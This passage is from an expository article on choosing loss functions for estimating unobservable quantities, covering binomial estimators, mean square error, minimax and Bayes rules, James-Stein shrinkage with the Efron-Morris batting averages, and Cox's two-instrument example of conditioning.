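# Choosing loss functions for estimating quantities that cannot be observed directly

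## Estimates, true values and loss functions

In statistics, a loss function takes an estimate or prediction and the true value, and returns a penalty that measures how bad the estimate or prediction is. This is simple when the true value is eventually observed, as when a forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature and a thermometer measures it the next day. Much of statistics, however, deals with quantities that can never be measured directly, such as the probability that a bent coin lands heads, the effect of a drug on one particular patient, or an AI system's disposition to deceive its users. People often estimate such quantities, but they can never compare their estimates with the true values.

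A statistician can judge an estimate of an unobservable quantity in two broad ways. One is to suppose a true value, work out which data sets it could have produced, and calculate how far off the estimates would be on average. The other is to test how well the estimate predicts things that are eventually recorded, without referring to the hidden value. The two approaches use different mathematics and do not always lead to the same choice of estimate.

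### The basic terms

Suppose someone runs ten independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success, and counts *x* successes. The *estimand* is the quantity being estimated, here *p*. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a number, such as *x*/10. The *estimate* is the number that the rule produces from one data set, which is 0.7 if there are seven successes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 13*, from a graduate course in statistics, treat the parameter as a fixed, unknown constant and the estimator as a random variable, since the data could have been different.

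FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells companies to settle the estimand before they choose an estimator, because "the effect of the drug" is ambiguous. For example, some patients in a cancer trial will switch to another treatment partway through. Until the company decides how the estimand should account for these patients, two competent analysts can produce different numbers without either making a mistake. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, goes further and asks researchers to state the target in terms that exist outside any statistical model.

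There are two obvious estimators for the ten trials. One is *x*/10, the maximum likelihood estimator, which is the value of *p* that makes the observed data most probable. The probability of a particular sequence with *x* successes is *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ˣ, which is largest at *p* = *x*/10.

The other is (*x* + 1)/12. It comes from treating *p* as uncertain and starting with a prior, a distribution over its possible values before any data arrive. If the prior is uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, Bayes' theorem gives a new distribution that is proportional to that same expression and has mean (*x* + 1)/12. The result is the same as adding one success and one failure to the data and then taking the proportion of successes. Laplace used this rule in the eighteenth century for the probability that the next trial succeeds. It pulls estimates towards one half. No successes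 give 0.083 instead of 0, ten give 0.917 instead of 1, and five give 0.5 under either rule.

Now for the penalties. Write θ for the true value and *a* for the estimate. The two most common loss functions are

squared loss: *L*(θ, *a*) = (*a* − θ)²

absolute loss: *L*(θ, *a*) = |*a* − θ|

If *p* were 0.6 and the estimate 0.7, the squared loss would be 0.01 and the absolute loss 0.1. Squared loss penalizes one large error more than several small errors with the same total. Neither loss is required, and the Carnegie Mellon University notes also list two others. One is (*a* − θ)²/(|θ| + 1), which gives an error more weight when the true value is close to zero. The other compares the distributions of data that *a* and θ imply, rather than the distance between *a* and θ.

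A loss belongs to one estimate. To judge an estimator, statisticians average the loss over the data the estimator might have met, and they call the average the *risk*:

*R*(θ, δ) = E_θ[*L*(θ, δ(*X*))]

Here δ is the estimator, *X* the data, and E_θ the expected value when the true value is θ. In words: fix a true value, list every data set it could give rise to, work out the loss on each, and average, giving each data set a weight equal to its probability. When the loss is squared, the risk is the *mean square error*. For the ten trials it is a sum of eleven terms, one for each possible count of successes:

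MSE(*p*) = Σ (from *x* = 0 to 10) C(10, *x*) *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ˣ (δ(*x*) − *p*)²

C(10, *x*) is the number of orders in which *x* successes can occur in ten trials. The average holds *p* fixed while the data vary, so ten of the eleven terms concern results that did not happen. It also gives a separate value for every possible *p*, and someone with the data does not know which one applies.

### Three uses of a loss function

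*Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions* (Hennig and Kutlukaya, 2007) distinguishes three uses of loss functions, and the same formula can serve for all of them. A loss function can score a prediction against an outcome observed later. It can score an estimate against a true parameter, which is generally never observed and has a meaning only if some statistical model holds. It can also define an estimator, when the statistician chooses the value that minimizes the total loss on the data already in hand.

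The ten trials give an example of all three. Let *y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After an eleventh trial, we can compute (*y*₁₁ − *a*)² but not (*p* − *a*)², because *p* is not observed. Minimizing the sum of (*yᵢ* − *a*)² over the ten recorded trials gives *a* = *x*/10, so *x*/10, the maximum likelihood estimator, is also the least squares estimator.

An estimate's distance from the true value is different from its distance from the data, and the difference is easier to see with absolute differences than with squared ones. With seven successes and three failures, recorded as 1s and 0s, the total absolute difference between an estimate *a* and the outcomes is 7(1 − *a*) + 3*a*, or 7 − 4*a*. Over the range from 0 to 1, this is smallest at *a* = 1. So a statistician who wanted an estimate of the success probability *p* with small absolute error, and who therefore minimized absolute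 differences on the data, would conclude that the trials always succeed, despite the three failures. This happens because the calculation minimizes the distance from *a* to the individual outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, rather than the distance from *a* to *p*.

A common, subtler version of the mistake is to assume that a line fitted by least squares must also predict new points best under squared loss. Hennig and Kutlukaya give an artificial counterexample in which nearly all the points lie along a line and one lies far off it. They compare least squares with a method that minimizes the median squared error and so is little affected by a stray point. Each point is left out in turn and predicted from lines fitted to the rest. Both methods predict the stray badly. When any other point is left out, the stray pulls the least squares line away from it, while the other method's line is almost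 exact. The total squared prediction error is therefore much larger for least squares. If several strays sit together in a suitable place, the result can reverse, because the remaining strays help least squares predict the one left out. Which method predicts better thus depends on the data and cannot be determined from the estimator's formula alone.

They also ran a simulation with 10,000 samples of twenty observations each from an exponential distribution, a lopsided distribution often used for waiting times. The task was to predict under absolute loss, for which the best single prediction is the distribution's median. The natural estimate is the sample median, which minimizes the absolute differences on the data. The alternative is to estimate the distribution's one parameter by maximum likelihood and calculate the median from it. The calculated median did better in 6,098 of the 10,000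 samples. This advantage is modest and depends on the data really being exponential. If they are not, the calculated median can be quite bad, whereas the sample median works well for a wide range of distributions.

The likelihood defines an estimator, but how much an error matters is a separate question. Results like the previous one lead some people to regard the likelihood as the "true" loss function that comes with a model, a view Hennig and Kutlukaya report meeting in private communication. This view has some support from a theorem that, in large samples and under several assumptions, maximum likelihood does at least as well as any other estimator for a broad class of symmetric losses. But the theorem assumes that the model is correct and that somebody has already decided which quantity to estimate. It also doesn't cover users for whom guessing too high is worse than guessing too low,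 and who may do better with a deliberately lowered estimate.

Finding the truth and predicting well can also require different methods, even with unlimited data. Two standard formulas for deciding how many terms a model should contain are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). As data accumulate, the BIC converges on the correct number of terms in many problems where the AIC does not. But the AIC often gives better predictions, because leaving out a term that belongs harms predictions more than including one that does not. Which formula is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to find the correct model or to predict well.

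### Ways of being unobservable

"Unobservable" covers several different situations, and they leave the estimator's user with different things to check.

In the mildest case, the quantity cannot be observed yet because it lies in the future. The turnover of a restaurant branch that has not opened is unknown today but will be in the accounts in a few years. Even in this case, the outcome being forecast may never be observed. Hennig and Kutlukaya point out that if early takings show the forecast to be badly wrong, the company will cut staff, run promotions or close the branch, and no one will learn what the turnover would have been had the branch carried on as planned.

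*Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) deals with quantities that cannot be observed even after the event. Its main example is the volatility of a financial asset, meaning the variance of its return on a particular day, given what was known beforehand. This variance cannot be calculated from the day's single return. If the expected return is zero, though, the squared return equals the variance on average, so analysts use it as a *proxy*, an observed stand-in for the variance. The proxy is rough. With normally distributed returns, it is less than a tenth of the true variance on about one day in four. Patton puts the true rates of inflation and GDP growth, as opposed to the announced ones, in the same class of problems.

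There is another reason the success rate *p* cannot be observed. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of trials in which an event occurs as the number of trials grows to "an idealized infinity" (Understanding Uncertainty, *The frequency interpretation*). Any actual record is finite, so a million trials would give a far more precise estimate of *p* than ten but still would not reach the limit. The limit is also meaningful only if the trials stay alike. If the coin wears down with use, there may be no single *p* to estimate.

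Collecting more data of the same kind does not bring us closer to knowing the effect of a treatment on one person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a fourth grader who could spend the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, with a test at the end. The effect of the new programme on that child is Y_t − Y_c, where Y_t is the child's score after the new programme and Y_c is the score after the standard one. The child goes through the year once, so only one of the two scores ever exists. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers usually change the estimand to the average effect over the population, which they estimate by giving some children one programme and some the other and taking the difference between the group averages. This average is useful, but it also depends on assumptions no one can fully test,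 and it may be a poor guide to the effect on the original child.

The last kind of quantity may exist only inside a model. Psychologists give people a set of test questions and explain the pattern of right and wrong answers by a *latent variable* such as intelligence. Under such a model, a person two standard deviations below average in intelligence might have a 0.70 chance of answering a certain item correctly. No one can check this relation directly, because intelligence is never observed. Researchers can only test whether the answers to many items are related to each other as the model implies.

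Researchers disagree about whether a score for a latent trait, such as intelligence, measures anything real. Operationalists, as Peterson describes them in *Methodological empiricism*, hold that latent traits exist only through the equations that define them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that latent variable analysis is hard to justify unless the variable stands for something real. They grant that a good fit does not prove that it does, since many different mechanisms could have produced the same scores. The disagreement matters for loss functions because an error is a distance from a true value. If the operationalists are right, it is unclear what true value an intelligence score would be estimating. A trait defined only by a model's equations also fails the requirement in *What Is Your Estimand?* that the target make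 sense outside the model.

### The question the ten trials raise

Most people will accept that the success rate *p* exists if the set-up is stable, and the model is about as simple as models get. Even so, the data may not settle which estimate of *p* is better. Suppose seven of ten trials succeed, so that one rule gives 0.700 and the other 0.667. If *p* is 0.6, their squared losses are 0.0100 and 0.0044, and the second estimate is better. If *p* is 0.8, the losses are 0.0100 and 0.0178, and the first is better. The losses are equal when *p* is about 0.683, and seven successes in ten are quite compatible with a rate on either side of that value.

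An eleventh trial does not directly settle which estimate is better, because its outcome will be 1 or 0 and will match neither 0.700 nor 0.667. But the outcome can be observed and recorded, so a score based on many such trials could be computed. The mean square error is closer to what one wanted to know, which is how far the estimate lies from *p*, but calculating it requires assuming a value of *p*. Someone who must report a single number still has to choose a rule, and needs a standard for calling one of the two better even though no one will ever observe *p*.

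## Mean square error averages over hypothetical cases

A statistician can calculate a rule's mean square error without knowing *p* by supposing a value for it, such as 0.5. Ten trials would then produce five successes with probability 0.246, four or six with probability 0.205 each, three or seven with probability 0.117 each, and so on down to 0.001 each for zero and ten. The rule *x*/10 has no error if the count is five, a squared error of 0.01 if it is four or six, 0.04 if it is three or seven, and so on up to 0.25 if it is zero or ten. The average of these squared errors, weighted by their probabilities, is the mean square error, 0.025. Repeating the calculation for every other value of *p* gives a curve showing how the rule's mean square error depends on *p*.

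Mean square error is a type of risk, and risk "involves hypothetical repetition of the sampling mechanism" (Berestycki and Sejdinovic, 2019, lecture slides). A rule with a small mean square error can therefore still be far off on the one set of trials observed.

The calculation also depends on the model. If someone had really run five trials and recorded each twice, the mean square error of *x*/10 would be double what the formula gives, and the user could not tell this from the formula.

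### Bias and variance

An estimator's errors come from two sources. Its average over all possible data sets may differ from the true value, and this difference is its *bias*. Its estimates also vary from one data set to the next, and the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average is its *variance*. The Carnegie Mellon University notes prove that the mean square error is exactly the squared bias plus the variance. Write *m* for the estimator's expected value when the true value is θ. Then

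δ − θ = (δ − *m*) + (*m* − θ)

and squaring both sides and averaging over the data gives

E_θ[(δ − θ)²] = E_θ[(δ − *m*)²] + (*m* − θ)² + 2(*m* − θ) E_θ[δ − *m*]

The last term is zero, because an estimator differs from its own expected value by zero on average. The two remaining terms are the variance and the squared bias.

In the ten trials, the count *x* has expected value 10*p* and variance 10*p*(1 − *p*). The rule *x*/10 therefore has expected value *p*, no bias, and a mean square error equal to its variance:

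MSE of *x*/10 = *p*(1 − *p*)/10

The rule (*x* + 1)/12 has expected value (10*p* + 1)/12, so its bias is (1 − 2*p*)/12. Its variance is 10*p*(1 − *p*)/144. Since (1 − 2*p*)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the sum simplifies:

MSE of (*x* + 1)/12 = [1 + 6*p*(1 − *p*)]/144

Dividing by 12 instead of 10 cuts the variance by about 31 per cent whatever *p* is, but (*x* + 1)/12 has a bias that is zero at *p* = 0.5 and grows to one twelfth as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If *p* is 0.5, the mean square errors are 0.025 for *x*/10 and 0.0174 for (*x* + 1)/12. If *p* is 0.01, they are 0.00099 and 0.0074, so *x*/10 is better by a factor of seven. The two errors are equal near *p* = 0.14 and *p* = 0.86.

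### Why no rule is best for every true value

No rule has the smallest mean square error at every *p*. A rule that ignores the data and always gives 0.3 has no error when *p* is 0.3. Every count from zero to ten is possible at that *p*, so any rule with no error there must give 0.3 for every count. By the same argument, a rule that was best at every *p* would also have to give 0.4 for every count, and no rule can do both.

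Statisticians therefore use a weaker comparison. One estimator *dominates* another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one true value. An estimator is *admissible* if no other estimator dominates it. The rule that always answers 0.3 is admissible by the argument just given, so an admissible estimator need not be a good one. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson make the same argument about estimates of a mean in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, and then write that "Inadmissibility is bad but admissibility isn't anything special".

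*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) gives less extreme examples, which put 80 per cent of the weight on a fixed guess and 20 per cent on *x*/10. With a guess of one half, the mean square error is 0.001 if *p* is 0.5 and 0.16 if *p* is 0 or 1. This rule is admissible too. Narrowing the choice further requires an additional requirement, and the three usual ones give different estimates from the same seven successes.

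### Unbiasedness, worst cases and priors

One way to make the problem much easier is to accept only unbiased estimators, meaning those with zero bias at every true value. The Cramér–Rao bound, derived in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, sets a minimum for the variance of any unbiased estimator. For the ten trials, that minimum is *p*(1 − *p*)/10, which is the variance of *x*/10, so *x*/10 is the best unbiased estimator whatever *p* is.

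Unbiasedness is a reasonable requirement when someone will later average many estimates. Suppose a thousand laboratories each run ten trials with *p* = 0.1. The average of their *x*/10 estimates will be close to 0.1, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average of their (*x* + 1)/12 estimates will be close to 0.167, and adding more laboratories will not remove the bias. But someone with a single set of ten trials gets no such cancellation, and the requirement still rules out any bias, however much it would reduce the variance. Unbiasedness also depends on how one expresses the quantity. Although *x*/10 is unbiased for *p*, its square overestimates *p*², the probability of two successes in a row, by *p*(1 − *p*)/10 on average.

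Another option is to choose the *minimax* estimator, the one whose largest risk over all true values is smallest. Hoff finds it for the ten trials by considering rules of the form (*x* + *a*)/(10 + *a* + *b*), which amount to adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. Each of these rules has the lowest average risk under some prior. If *a* and *b* are both √10/2, or about 1.58, the terms that contain *p* cancel, and the mean square error is 0.0144 whatever *p* is.

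A rule with constant risk that is also best on average under some prior must be minimax. If its constant risk is *r*, every other rule has an average risk of at least *r* under that prior. Such a rule must have a risk of at least *r* somewhere, so its worst case cannot be better.

The remaining option is to average the risk over *p* as well, with weights from a prior, and choose the estimator with the lowest average. If all values of *p* are equally plausible, *p*(1 − *p*) averages one sixth. The mean square errors of *x*/10 and (*x* + 1)/12 then average 1/60 and 1/72, or 0.0167 and 0.0139. No estimator has a lower average than (*x* + 1)/12 under this prior.

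| | *x*/10 | (*x* + 1)/12 | (*x* + 1.58)/13.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean square error if *p* = 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.0074 | 0.0144 |
| Mean square error if *p* = 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0107 | 0.0144 |
| Mean square error if *p* = 0.3 | 0.0210 | 0.0157 | 0.0144 |
| Mean square error if *p* = 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |
| Largest value for any *p* | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |
| Average over a uniform prior | 0.0167 | 0.0139 | 0.0144 |
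| Estimate from seven successes | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.652 |

The minimax rule protects against large errors when *p* is near one half, where estimation is hardest, whether or not such values are likely. For a rare event with *p* = 0.01, the minimax rule's mean square error is about fifteen times that of the plain proportion, *x*/10. The range of *p* over which the minimax rule has the smaller mean square error also narrows with more data, from about 0.17 to 0.83 with ten trials to about 0.38 to 0.62 with a thousand.

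The difference between two minimax estimates also need not be the minimax estimate of the difference. Suppose seven of ten patients recover on one treatment and four of ten on another. Subtracting the minimax estimates of the two recovery rates gives 0.228, but the minimax estimate of the difference, from the formula that Hoff derives, is 0.245.

The result of averaging over a prior depends just as heavily on the prior. If *p* is the failure rate of a well-tested machine, someone might think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The average mean square errors are then 0.0047 for *x*/10 and 0.0089 for (*x* + 1)/12, which reverses the ranking. Someone with a good reason for a particular prior can defend the resulting choice, but picking the uniform prior for convenience only replaces an arbitrary choice of estimator with an arbitrary choice of prior.

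All of this assumes squared loss. Hoff points out that *x*/10 becomes minimax if the loss is (*a* − *p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which penalizes an error more when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The risk of *x*/10 is then one tenth at every *p*. So two people with the same data and model who both want to limit their worst case can report 0.652 and 0.700 because they measure error differently.

### Three divisors for a variance

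Estimating a variance shows the effect of the loss function even more clearly. Suppose *n* measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and unknown variance *v*. Nearly everyone estimates *v* by *s* = *Q*/*c*, where *Q* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their average, and *c* is a constant. The best choice of *c* depends on the loss function.

The ratio *Q*/*v* has a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of *n* − 1 independent squared standard normal variables. Its mean is *n* − 1, the mean of its square is (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1), and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(*n* − 3) if *n* is greater than three. These means are enough to find the best divisor under three losses.

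Under squared loss, the risk is

*v*²[(*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)/*c*² − 2(*n* − 1)/*c* + 1]

which is smallest when *c* = *n* + 1. With ten measurements, the mean square error is 0.182*v*² for a divisor of 11 and 0.222*v*² for the usual divisor of 9, which makes the estimate unbiased.

Now let the loss be *s*/*v* − ln(*s*/*v*) − 1, which depends only on the ratio *s*/*v* and is zero when *s* equals *v*. James and Stein use a version of it for several variables in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. The expected loss is (*n* − 1)/*c* + ln *c* plus a term that does not contain *c*, so it is smallest when *c* = *n* − 1.

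Swapping *s* and *v* gives the loss *v*/*s* − ln(*v*/*s*) − 1, which is also zero when the estimate is right. Its expected value is *c*/(*n* − 3) − ln *c* plus a term that doesn't depend on *c*, so the best divisor is *c* = *n* − 3.

The losses differ in how they treat estimates that are too low and too high:

| Loss | Penalty if *s* is half of *v* | Penalty if *s* is twice *v* | Best divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
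| (*s* − *v*)² | 0.25*v*² | 1.00*v*² | *n* + 1 |
| *s*/*v* − ln(*s*/*v*) − 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | *n* − 1 |
| *v*/*s* − ln(*v*/*s*) − 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | *n* − 3 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each row has its own scale. Squared loss penalizes an estimate of twice the true variance four times as much as an estimate of half of it, so it leads to the largest divisor and the lowest estimate. The *v*/*s* loss penalizes halving more than doubling and leads to the highest estimate.

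If ten measurements have a sum of squares of 693, the three estimates are 63, 77 and 99. The highest is more than half as large again as the lowest, and everyone agrees on the data, the normal distribution and the use of expected loss. With a thousand measurements the gap would be 0.4 per cent, so the choice matters mainly for small samples. But no later measurement of *v* will show which penalty was appropriate. The analyst has to decide beforehand whether too low a variance is worse than too high a one. (If a noisy but unbiased observation later stands in for *v*, squared loss and the *v*/*s* loss still work, while the *s*/*v* loss does not.)

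### Estimating several means at once

*Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein, 1956) considers how to estimate several means from one measurement of each. The measurements are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, this estimator is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more.

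James and Stein give an explicit formula for a better one. With *k* means and measurements *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, their estimate of the *i*th mean is

[1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*] *X*ᵢ, where *S* = *X*₁² + … + *X*ₖ²

Measurements of 1, 2 and 3, for example, give *S* = 14, so the multiplier is 1 − 1/14 and the estimates are about 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. Each measurement moves towards zero by the same proportion, which depends on all of them.

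The total mean square error of the unadjusted measurements is *k*, whatever the true means are. The James–Stein estimator's total error is always lower. It is 2 if all the true means are zero, which is a fifth of *k* when there are ten means, and it rises towards *k* as the means move away from zero. The statistician can shrink the measurements towards any point chosen in advance, not just zero, and the total error falls most if that point is close to the true means.

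To see where the number three comes from, replace *k* − 2 in the formula with a constant *b*. James and Stein show that the total mean square error is then

*k* − *b*[2(*k* − 2) − *b*] E[1/*S*]

Shrinking helps if the amount subtracted is positive, which requires *b* to be between 0 and 2(*k* − 2). The best choice is *b* = *k* − 2. With one or two means, no positive *b* satisfies the condition. This argument excludes only estimators of this form, but a separate proof shows that for one or two means no estimator of any form dominates the measurements.

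Splitting the error into bias and variance helps explain the result. The unadjusted measurements have no bias, so all their error is variance. Vassend and colleagues argue that shrinking the estimates towards a common point makes them vary less with the noise, and that this reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. The common point must be fairly stable, though. They describe a procedure that picks a random point near the measurements and shrinks towards that, and it has a larger expected error than no shrinking at all.

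One can also derive the formula from a prior. Suppose the true means come from a normal distribution around zero with variance τ². The best estimate under squared loss then shrinks each measurement by the fraction 1/(1 + τ²). Although τ² is unknown, the measurements tend to lie close to zero when it is small, and (*k* − 2)/*S* is an unbiased estimate of the required fraction. The James–Stein estimator thus takes its prior partly from the data. Surprisingly, its total error is lower even if the true means never came from any such distribution.

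### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on baseball batting averages, the proportion of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. They tried to predict the averages of 18 major league players over the rest of the 1970 season from their averages over their first 45 turns. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because the method should do worst with an extreme case. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 turns in its reports of 26 April and 3 May.

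They transformed the averages so that each had a variance close to 1, and shrank them towards the group average instead of a point chosen in advance. Because they also estimated the centre from the data, the formula uses *k* − 3 instead of *k* − 2 and needs at least four players. The early averages varied little more than they would by chance, so the formula removed 79 per cent of each player's distance from the group average.

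On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, a ratio of 3.5. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson, for example, hit .316 over the rest of the season. His early average of .178 and shrunken estimate of .244 were both much too low, but the shrunken estimate was closer.

Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He started at .400, the formula reduced this to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The difference between the two errors is tiny, but his case illustrates a risk. The theorem guarantees a lower total mean square error, but not a lower one for each player. With 18 players, the formula's mean square error for one of them can be as much as 4.6 times that of his early average if his true ability is far enough from everyone else's.

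Efron and Morris therefore also tested a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from the player's own average. One version caps the largest individual mean square error at 1.52 times the usual figure and keeps 80 per cent of the expected reduction in total error. It put Clemente at .351, very close to his later average. Its total advantage over the early averages was smaller, with a ratio of 3.01 instead of 3.5.

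### Whose errors to add together

The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. If the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago were added to the 18 batting averages, shrinking all 19 together would still reduce the total expected error.

Vassend and colleagues use this example to show that the estimate can depend on how one describes the data. Suppose that 40 per cent of a sample of Chicago cars are foreign. The average of the nineteen proportions is below 30 per cent, so the estimate for foreign cars moves down from 40. But someone who recorded the same sample as 60 per cent domestic would move that figure down as well, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100 per cent. The adjustment lowers the expected total error under either description, yet the resulting estimates for Chicago contradict each other. The unadjusted proportions are consistent because they add up to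 100 per cent.

They conclude that the best estimate depends on both the evidence and the estimator's user, who must decide whether to minimize the total error over a group of problems or the error in each one. They call this view *holistic pragmatism*. Two people with identical data can reasonably report different estimates of the same mean if one cares about the total error and the other about the error in each mean. A team that wants good forecasts for its whole roster has reason to shrink its estimates, but Clemente, negotiating his own salary, has no reason to accept a lower figure just because it improves the forecasts for seventeen other people.

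This view conflicts with a common Bayesian one, on which probabilities are a person's reasonable degrees of belief. Suppose someone believes two quantities are unrelated, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. The expected total loss, given the data, is then a sum of two parts with no estimate in common, so minimizing the sum means minimizing each part separately. Such a person gains nothing by combining batting averages with cars. A Bayesian can still shrink the estimates by adopting a prior under which the quantities lie close together, but that prior would not describe the beliefs of someone who thinks they are unrelated.

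Vassend and colleagues also stress that the theorem ranks the estimators only if one already accepts that a dominating estimator is better. The econometrician Aris Spanos rejects this premise because it can place a biased estimator above an unbiased one. Vassend and colleagues defend it by arguing that real data are always finite, so it is reasonable to want a small expected error now instead of a guarantee about unlimited data.

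The dilemma between the group and the individual is less severe when the true values are similar. If all the means are close together, shrinking adds so little bias that it can lower the expected error for each. Background knowledge may justify assuming this closeness for the average heights of people in several northern European countries, and for most professional baseball players, excluding known exceptions such as Clemente. There is no general rule for how close the means must be, and Vassend and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

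The baseball result is persuasive partly because Efron and Morris could check it. They compared the estimates with the players' averages from the rest of the season, because nobody can observe true ability. Chance affects the later averages too, especially for Max Alvis, who batted only 70 more times. As Efron and Morris note, this variation adds about the same amount to the error of every method, so the ratio of 3.5 probably understates the advantage of shrinking. The result still comes from a single season, whereas the theorem concerns an average over many.

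Efron and Morris had no such check when they applied a similar method to toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate, 29 per cent above what its age distribution would predict, had a very imprecise measurement. Shrinking reduced its excess to 3.5 per cent and moved it from first place to twelfth. The case for the new ranking rested on expected errors calculated from their model.

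## Criteria that use only the data in hand

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two instruments will measure a quantity θ. Both instruments are unbiased, but one has an error variance of 1 and the other 100. Averaged over the toss, the reading has a mean square error of 50.5. This figure is correct but of little use to anyone who has taken a reading, because they know which instrument they used and therefore whether their mean square error is 1 or 100.

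*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) uses this example, with the variances left as symbols, to show how averaging over both instruments can mislead. If every user reports an interval of the reading plus or minus 16.4, the interval contains θ 90 per cent of the time with the imprecise instrument and practically always with the precise one, for an average of 95 per cent. But the interval is too narrow to give users of the imprecise instrument 95 per cent coverage, and much wider than users of the precise one need, since plus or minus 1.96 would give them 95 per cent.

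Judging procedures by their performance over many repetitions can even favour such a procedure. Cox considers a test of whether θ is zero or a positive value about as large as the imprecise instrument's standard deviation, which is 10 here. The test is allowed to wrongly reject zero 5 per cent of the time. Applying this limit to each instrument separately means rejecting zero for readings above 16.4 with the imprecise instrument and above 1.64 with the precise one. The most powerful test overall uses thresholds of about 12.8 and 5. It wrongly rejects zero nearly 10 per cent of the time with the imprecise instrument and almost never with the precise one. If θ is 10, it detects this 69 per cent of the time overall, compared with 63 per cent when the limit is applied separately.

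The drawback is that a reading of 14 from the imprecise instrument now counts as significant. If θ were zero, that instrument would give a reading at least this high 8 per cent of the time. The result passes a 5 per cent test only because the coin toss might have selected the other instrument.

Cox concludes that if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", the calculation should take the choice of instrument as given. More generally, it should take as given any feature of the data whose probability does not depend on the estimand. Fisher called such a feature an *ancillary statistic*, and statisticians call this rule the conditionality principle.

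### The limits of conditioning

Conditioning on the instrument removes the average over instruments, but the variance of 1 is still an average over readings that the precise instrument might have given. In the ten trials, there is no coin toss to condition on, and the count *x* is not ancillary because its probabilities depend on *p*. If a coin had decided between ten trials and a thousand, a statistician following the principle would use the mean square error for the number actually run, but that would not help in choosing between *x*/10 and (*x* + 1)/12.

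Mayo (2017), in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*, recalls a long-standing belief that this principle entails the likelihood principle, which makes error rates over other possible data sets irrelevant once the data are known. Mayo published arguments against the entailment in 2010 and 2014. A comment on Mayo's post quotes Erich Lehmann, who wrote in 1993 that the choice of what to condition on should come before questions of power. But he also described "the lack of clear principles for selecting the appropriate framework" as a fundamental gap. Conditioning on too little gives figures like 50.5, while conditioning on all the data leaves no random variation from which to calculate an error rate.

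Textbooks also disagree about whether a single estimate can be judged. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog quotes a 1980s econometrics textbook that tells students to evaluate the rule that produces an estimate, since "particular estimates cannot be judged good or bad". The textbook chapter *the 'unbiased-estimator' fallacy* takes the opposite view and questions why someone with one data set should care how its estimate would combine with infinitely many others. Three criteria apply to a single estimate from a single data set: how closely it fits the data, how probable it makes the data, and how large its error is likely to be given the data and a prior.

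### Closeness of fit

Suppose all ten trials fail, so that *x* = 0. With failures recorded as 0s, the estimate 0 has a total squared distance of zero from the outcomes, while 1/12, the estimate from the rule (*x* + 1)/12, has a total of 0.069. Judged by closeness of fit, 0 is therefore the better estimate, although few people would conclude from ten failures that success is impossible.

More generally, fit can never favour shrinking. When there is one measurement for each of several means, using the measurements as the estimates gives a perfect fit. By this criterion, the early batting averages were the best estimates for Efron and Morris's baseball players, but the shrunken averages had less than a third of the squared error in predicting the players' averages over the rest of the season.

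One can correct for this by adding a penalty for following the data too closely. Suppose there are *k* measurements, each with variance 1, and the statistician multiplies all of them by a constant *c*. The total mean square error is *c*²*k* + (1 − *c*)²*M*, where *M* is the sum of the squared true means. Nobody knows *M*, but if *S* is the sum of the squared measurements, *S* − *k* is an unbiased estimate of it. Substituting this and rearranging gives

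estimated total error = (1 − *c*)²*S* + *k*(2*c* − 1)

The first term is the squared distance from the data, and the second is the penalty, which grows with *c*. The minimum is at *c* = 1 − *k*/*S*, very close to the James–Stein multiplier of 1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*. Kasy (2025), in *Shrinkage in the Normal means model*, lists this use of Stein's unbiased risk estimate among three ways of almost arriving at the James–Stein estimator. The risk estimate requires only the data in hand, but the reason to trust it is that it is right on average over all the data sets that could have occurred.

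### Likelihood

The likelihood of a value of *p* is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. After ten failures it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 1 at *p* = 0 and 0.42 at *p* = 1/12, so choosing the value with the higher likelihood also gives 0. After seven successes, the likelihood is only 1.03 times as high at 0.700 as at 0.667.

Likelihood avoids the two-instrument problem. The probability of the coin's result is one half for every θ, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ. As Cox points out, the ratio is the same whether or not one conditions on the instrument.

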